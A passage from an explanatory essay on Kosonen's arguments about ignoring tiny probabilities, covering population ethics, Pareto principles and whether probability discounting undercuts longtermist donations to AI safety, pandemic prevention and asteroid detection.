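| 0.999, split among a million states below the threshold | −100 | 100 |
| The remainder, about 0.001 | −100 | Just below 80 |

The discounter still prefers the gamble, even though it almost certainly leads to hell and the safe option almost certainly leads to heaven. With more people in each outcome, this becomes a claim about populations, which Barrington calls the Preposterous Conclusion.

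The last change depends on ignoring states one by one, which is the individuation problem again. Barrington acknowledges that a rule based on a prospect's total chance of a great life could avoid it, since 0.999 is far above any plausible threshold. Tail Discounting would avoid it too, because it removes only a millionth of the probability from each end of the safe option, which leaves nearly all of the chance of heaven. Kosonen already adds up chances across people in her argument, so a rule of this kind would suit her.

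But the earlier changes are already a problem for the discounter without the last one. Just before that change, the gamble gives hell with a probability of 0.999999, while the safe option almost certainly gives a life just below greatness, and she still takes the gamble. She could treat avoiding horrible lives as equally important, but Barrington answers that the same problem then arises with lives just above the horrible range. If she gives that priority to avoiding every life not worth living, she must refuse a near-certain very good life because of a one-in-a-million risk of a life slightly worse than nothing.

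In the chapter on the paradox, Kosonen cites this criticism without answering it. Her case against the inductive step still holds, because it requires only that a chance of an excellent life outweigh 1,001 mediocre ones. Barrington argues against strict superiority combined with a threshold. Someone who wants to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion this way still needs a theory that gives excellent lives special weight without neglecting hell.

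### Celebratory Gunfire and the price of discounting

Kosonen also argues that a discounter must give up Ex Ante Pareto altogether, a principle that bounded utilities violate too. In her example, Celebratory Gunfire, someone shoots into the air above a crowd. Everyone feels a few seconds of excitement. Each person's chance of being hit is negligible, but the bullet will probably hit someone. Suppose, for instance, that the crowd contains ten million people and the bullet has an even chance of hitting one of them. Each person's risk is then 1 in 20 million. If you ignore that risk, shooting is better for everyone, and Ex Ante Pareto implies that it is better overall. That conclusion is plainly wrong, so a discounter has to reject the principle.

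The case doesn't directly refute Weak Pareto for Equal Risk as Nebel states it, because the person who is hit ends up worse off than the others, and the principle covers only prospects without that kind of inequality. For those prospects, the argument against the principle has to rely on the example of the couples.

It is also unclear that the Pareto principle is the source of the problem in the shooting case. If the bullet would kill someone with forty years left to live, a 1 in 20 million risk shortens each person's life by about a minute in expectation, which probably outweighs the excitement. An ordinary expected utility maximiser can therefore hold that shooting is worse for each person and worse overall. The conflict arises only because the discounter ignores the risk to each person. In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020) similarly object to thresholds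 in general, arguing that a threshold either leads us to ignore risks we shouldn't, such as the sure death of a person, or can't be used by ordinary people with limited information.

Sometimes an act does seem right because it is good for each person in advance. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, discusses a vaccine that would protect a hundred million children from a serious but non-fatal disease, with an independent one-in-a-million risk of killing each child. It would probably kill about a hundred children, yet if the disease is bad enough, vaccinating seems right because it is in every child's interest. A discounter can agree, since the total benefit may outweigh the deaths. But the vaccine is good for each child even without discounting the risk, whereas the gunfire seems good for each person only if the risk is ignored. This suggests that the discounter goes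 wrong in her judgement about individuals.

Kosonen counts the difference between what is good for individuals and what is good overall as a drawback of Probability Discounting. She thinks Sally's parents may choose Z for their daughter's sake even when many other couples face the same choice. If all the couples do so, they together bring about a worse outcome overall, so this is an Each-We Dilemma. A single agent facing the whole series of choices could plan not to ignore the chance in any of them, but that would require Resolute Choice, which Kosonen rejects.

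There are also reasons to doubt Weak Pareto for Equal Risk that don't involve ignoring tiny probabilities. Francis describes two prospects that can be illustrated with a million groups of ten billion possible people and a million and one equally likely states. In each of the first million states, a different group exists, and in the last state all the groups do. The first prospect gives people excellent lives in the first million states and mediocre lives in the last. The second gives them slightly better mediocre lives in the first million states and excellent lives in the last. Everyone has the same chance of an excellent life under both, and the second prospect offers a better mediocre life, so the second is better according to the principle. Yet in every state but the last, it gives ten billion people mediocre lives instead of excellent ones.

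Nebel allows that rejecting the principle might be the least bad option. He speculates that we may value love and creative work partly for their own sake, not only because they are good for the people who have them. The world could then be worse without them even if everyone's prospects were better. He finds this explanation uncomfortable because it seems to give more weight to the contents of people's lives than to the people. But it would block the second stage of his argument without any threshold.

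Discounting also doesn't help against arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion that involve no risk. In the mere addition paradox, as Nebel presents it, ten billion people start at level 100. Raising them to 111 and adding 9.99 trillion people at level 1 seems to make things better. Putting everyone at level 2 then seems better still, since it raises total well-being and removes the inequality. Neither step involves a tiny probability that could be ignored. This is Francis's main reason for leaning towards keeping Weak Pareto for Equal Risk and accepting the Repugnant Conclusion.

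## Does ignoring tiny probabilities undercut the case for reducing existential risk?

Longtermism is the view that, in the most important decisions, our acts affect the world's expected value mainly through the far future. One common argument for it concerns existential risks, most clearly extinction, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Kosonen cites the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who calculate that if 100 trillion people are still to come, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth as much as saving a million lives.

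This resembles the reasoning that leads people to pay Pascal's mugger. In an example Kosonen takes from Balfour, a stranger in a pub tells you that a secret organisation is preparing a disease that will make Earth uninhabitable. He says the brewery that supplies the pub is also developing vaccines but needs another £2 for its electricity bill, so you can save humanity by buying him a pint. If such a tiny chance of saving humanity shouldn't persuade you to buy the pint, perhaps it shouldn't decide where you donate either.

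Kosonen argues that Probability Discounting does not undermine Longtermism. She answers three objections, which she calls the Low Risks, Small Future and No Difference Arguments.

### Are the risks small enough to ignore?

According to the Low Risks Argument, existential catastrophes are so improbable that we should decide as if they will not happen. Kosonen answers mainly with published estimates. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord puts the total risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 6, with 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics. Greaves and MacAskill consider 1 in 1,000 a very conservative figure for an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, and even that is ten times Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000.

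Other risks are much smaller. Estimates for an extinction-level pandemic this century range from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50, while the figure for a large asteroid is 1 in 15 billion, a probability both Buffon and Condorcet would ignore. The reply therefore depends heavily on AI. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that many longtermists consider AI the leading existential risk of this century, so doubts about the arguments for that risk may weaken the case for Longtermism too. But the doubts would have to be extreme to make the risk negligible. Dividing Ord's estimate for an AI catastrophe by a hundred still leaves a probability of 1 in 1,000.

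Kosonen also argues that Tail Discounting would take extinction into account even if it were very improbable, because the rule ignores only the best and worst outcomes. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000, extinction has a probability of 1 in a million, and there is a 10% chance of a future with so much suffering that it is worse than extinction. At the bottom of the range, the rule ignores only part of the chance of those terrible futures, so extinction still counts. She thinks both better and worse futures are likely enough for this to work. However, the possibility of terrible futures also makes preventing extinction less valuable, since humanity might survive and end up in one of them.

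### How many future people would it take?

According to the Small Future Argument, extinction is a serious possibility, but too little is at stake once we ignore unlikely scenarios such as space settlement and digital minds. Under Tail Discounting, we might well ignore these scenarios because they are among the best outcomes. Kosonen therefore calculates how many future lives must be at stake for Longtermism to hold, using the example of a donor, Shivani, who has $10,000 to give.

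The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bednets and saves a life for a little over $4,000, so Shivani's $10,000 could save about 2.5 lives. For AI safety, Kosonen starts with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe in the next hundred years. She assumes that spending $1 billion would lower this risk by 1% of its size, or 1 in 100,000 in absolute terms. Shivani's gift is a hundred-thousandth of that sum, so it cuts the risk by 1 in 10 billion. It therefore does more good than the bednets if the expected number of future lives is above 2.5 × 10 billion, or 25 billion.

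| Use of $10,000 | Cut in risk this century | Future lives required | Human lifespan required |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion | 265 years |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion | 900,000 years |
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 83,000 trillion | 600 million years |

The lifespans are based on a constant population of 11 billion people who each live for 80 years. At that rate, 25 billion lives take about 182 years. Kosonen takes the far future to begin in a hundred years. If the risk of extinction is the same every year, an expected lifespan of 265 years gives an expected 182 years after the first hundred. For the expected lifespan to be that long, the yearly risk must be at most 0.38%. Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 per century is about 0.18% a year, which is below that limit.

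The AI result does not depend on humanity surviving for an improbably long time. Even at the maximum yearly risk, 264 of the 265 expected years come from the first 2,000 years. Humanity has a 1 in 2,000 chance of lasting that long, which even Buffon would not ignore.

Donations to pandemic prevention and asteroid detection would beat bednets only if the world became much safer. If humanity lasted about a million years, the average for a hominin species, that would be just long enough for pandemic prevention to beat them. But if the risk stayed at Ord's level, humanity could expect only about 550 more years, and neither donation would come close. Kosonen adds that it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that space settlement and digital minds will never happen. If either has a non-negligible probability, the expected number of future lives is far greater.

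David Thorstad raises a problem for people who think existential risk is high. If the risk is high in every century, humanity probably won't last long, so there is less future to save. If r is the risk in each century and v is the value of one century of human life, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by fr, and surviving is worth v/r, so the gain is fv. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only one extra century of human life.

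On Kosonen's assumptions, a century contains about 14 billion lives. If the total risk is 1 in 6, Shivani's AI donation removes about 6 ten-billionths of that risk. In this model, that is worth about eight lives, seven of them after this century. This is still more than the 2.5 lives the bednets would save, but the bednets would do more good if the AI donation were only a quarter as effective.

The gain is much larger if we live in a "time of perils", a dangerous period after which the risk falls sharply, perhaps once humanity has got through the development of advanced AI. Kosonen considers this possible, while Thorstad argues that it is probably false. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) describes a related effect in economics: a greater danger of extinction makes people value long-term investments less, which weakens their incentive to prevent extinction.

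Kosonen's inputs date from 2017 to 2021, but newer surveys do not change the result for AI. She cites a median expert estimate of 5% for an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that 1,321 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 again gave a median of 5% for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

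*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that the wording of such questions can matter a great deal, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four versions of this question all produced medians of at least 5%. Researchers also expect advanced AI sooner than they used to. The 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of machines that can outperform people at every task by 2047, while the estimate Kosonen used put the date at 2061.

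If the risk this century is 5% instead of 0.1%, Shivani's donation cuts it by 1 in 200 million, and she needs only 500 million future lives for it to match bednets. The price of bednets would have to change a lot to matter. Even if bednets saved a life for $400, a tenth of the price she assumes, the AI donation would need 5 billion future lives with the 5% figure, or 250 billion with the 0.1% figure. The assumption that $1 billion lowers AI risk by 1% is much less secure, because it is Greaves and MacAskill's judgement and surveys about the size of the risk do not test it.

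The calculation also treats adding a future life as equal in value to saving a present one. People who hold person-affecting views, which value outcomes by how they affect particular people, need not agree. *Prudential longtermism* (Gustafsson and Kosonen 2022) argues that such views may still support Longtermism, because the far future may matter most for your own expected well-being. But this seems to require a chance that you will live into the far future, and someone who discounts tiny probabilities might ignore that chance.

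### One donor's chance of making a difference

The No Difference Argument accepts that the risk is large and the future valuable, but holds that one person is too unlikely to affect the outcome. In an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen calls this the strongest of the three objections. State Discounting expresses it naturally. If Shivani compares giving to AI safety with doing nothing, there are three possible states:

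| | Catastrophe either way | Her donation decides | No catastrophe either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | about 0.001 | 10^-10 | about 0.999 |
| Give to AI safety | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| Do nothing | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |

If her threshold is above 1 in 10 billion, she ignores the middle state, and her donation seems to achieve nothing. The bednets save two lives for certain (rounding down), so she buys them.

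Kosonen raises the individuation problem again, objecting that this way of dividing the states is arbitrary. An AI catastrophe could happen in many ways that differ in value, so if Shivani divides the states by the value of their outcomes, the middle state splits into many less probable ones. She might then ignore her chance of preventing a catastrophe even if the total chance were high. Dividing states by value also leads to the dominance failures and circular rankings of State Discounting.

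If she divides the states by comparing all her options at once, adding asteroid detection to her list could divide them further and push her chance of making a difference below the threshold. Longtermism could then become false in her situation merely because she found another way to help the far future.

These criticisms don't defeat the No Difference Argument, because it doesn't need State Discounting. The baseline form of Tail Discounting ranks the changes an act might make compared with doing nothing, and ignores the extremes. Preventing a catastrophe would be an extreme and very improbable change, so Shivani would ignore it however she divides the states. Ordinary Tail Discounting, which applies to final outcomes, would treat her donation as slightly reducing the probability of catastrophe. But it may also imply that she should pay Pascal's mugger, so someone who wants to refuse him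 has a reason to prefer the baseline form.

We have a general reason to be wary of baseline views in ethics. A paper listed on PhilPeople describes true benevolence as a desire for the world to be better, and argues that this can diverge from a desire to make a difference. A donor who cares mainly about the changes she is likely to cause may choose a worse prospect for the world.

How much the objection matters also depends on the threshold. Kosonen does not compare each donation with each proposed threshold, but at Monton's threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion, Shivani should count the AI and pandemic donations and ignore the asteroid one. At Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, she should ignore all three, and should still ignore the AI donation if the risk from AI were 5%. Kosonen notes that, by coincidence, Monton's threshold equals the estimated reduction in extinction risk from each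 $100 spent on NASA's search for dangerous asteroids.

### Adding up everyone's chances

Kosonen's more general reply is that people who ignore their own small chances can together bring about a disaster. In her main example, an asteroid will almost certainly hit Earth unless someone stops it. There are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of success and a small cost to use. Suppose a million people each control one system with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. If they all try, the chance that at least one succeeds is above 99.99%. But a discounter with Buffon's threshold ignores her own chance and doesn't use her system, because that saves the cost. If everyone reasons this way, nobody tries to stop the asteroid and it almost certainly hits.

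This is an Each-We Dilemma, Derek Parfit's term for a case in which each person does better by a theory's standards but all of them together do worse. Unlike a Prisoner's Dilemma, it can arise among people who are perfectly altruistic and accept the same moral theory. A common answer to such problems is that a small chance of a huge benefit can justify acting. For example, one vote is very unlikely to decide an election, but it would affect millions of people if it did. A discounter cannot give this answer if the chance is below her threshold.

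Kosonen says discounters can escape the dilemma only by accepting **Collective Difference-Making**, the view that you should take other people's choices into account and ask whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. This might mean lowering your threshold until such dilemmas disappear, or treating everyone's choices as if one person faced them all in sequence. The view does not require paying Pascal's mugger. He either has magical powers or he doesn't, so people's chances of making a difference do not add up, even if a googolplex of them pay him.

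Donations to AI safety do add up in Kosonen's example. A hundred thousand donors like Shivani would give $1 billion and cut the risk by 1 in 100,000. Her figures also give collective results for the other causes:

| Collective spending | Cut in risk this century | Thresholds it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion on AI safety | 1 in 100,000 | Condorcet, Monton |
| $250 billion on pandemic prevention | 1 in 2.2 million | Monton |
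| $1.2 billion on asteroid detection | 1 in 300 billion | Monton |

None of these reaches Buffon's threshold. AI safety would easily reach it if the risk were 5%, since $1 billion would then cut the risk by 1 in 2,000. Pandemic prevention would reach it if the risk were as high as 1 in 50. Asteroid detection is far below both eighteenth-century thresholds. Kosonen accepts that there may be existential risks we cannot affect even by acting together, so discounting could still influence which risks longtermists should work on.

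It is harder to say why a group's chance should matter to one person. Kosonen considers several possible justifications:

- Groups may have reasons to act, which give each member a reason to do their part.
- Your act may help to cause an outcome even if the outcome does not depend on it. On Julia Nefsky's view, this can happen when it is still open whether enough people will act, though it is unclear whether she would apply it to the asteroid case.
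- Rule-consequentialism tells people to follow the rules whose acceptance would have the best results, and a rule of trying to stop the asteroid would save Earth.
- Evidential Decision Theory judges an act by what you should expect if you choose it. If other people are enough like you, your decision to try is evidence that they will try too.

A commenter on *Summary*, a forum post about Kosonen's working paper, doubts that a utilitarian can accept most of this, because utilitarians compare the options open to them, and what everyone could do together is not one of those options. The commenter thinks Evidential Decision Theory could help, but probably only if the universe contains a vast number of similar agents, which the commenter considers fairly likely.

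Collective Difference-Making also violates **Separability**, the principle that if one prospect is better than another, it stays better when you add the same independent events far away to both. In the asteroid case, you should do nothing if nobody else has a defence system, but you should try if enough others do, even if they live on distant planets and face other asteroids. You could ignore distant people's choices, but then you might face an Each-We Dilemma with them. The more people you include, the less often you can ignore a small chance, and in a large enough universe you might never ignore one. You would also need to know roughly how many people face such choices, and Kosonen leaves open whether they must also be willing to act on their own small chances.

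### Does the final dilemma work?

Kosonen does not try to solve these problems, because she thinks her conclusion holds whether or not Collective Difference-Making is plausible. If it is plausible, Shivani and the other donors together have a non-negligible chance of preventing a catastrophe, so Shivani shouldn't ignore her contribution. If it is implausible, discounting tiny probabilities leads to Each-We Dilemmas, which makes discounting implausible too.

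The second possibility is an argument against discounting, so it does not reconcile discounting with Longtermism. Suppose someone has Buffon's threshold, uses doing nothing as her baseline and refuses to count other people's chances. She would still choose the bednets, so Longtermism would be false in her situation. She would also have to let the asteroid hit, but defenders of discounting might accept this, since they already accept other serious problems, including violations of Independence and Ex Ante Pareto.

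The commenter on *Summary* suggests that it may not matter much if things would go badly were everyone to follow your rule, because you do not choose how everyone else acts. This is a fair answer when nobody else faces your choice, but it is weaker when many people do, as with elections or donations to AI safety, because the loss is then real.

Other work gives some support to rejecting discounting. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that the intuitions against letting tiny chances of vast value decide our choices cannot be sustained in full generality. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues that it is difficult to find a view that undermines the main longtermist projects without also undermining voting, wearing a seatbelt or building safer nuclear reactors. The seatbelt comparison is not very close, because a discounter can consider a lifetime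 of car journeys together, and the total risk of a serious crash is well above Buffon's threshold. Forty yearly donations like Shivani's would still have only a 1 in 250 million chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. Voting is more similar, since even over a lifetime one person may have only a negligible chance of deciding a national election. A discounter who ignores Shivani's chance would need some other reason to vote.
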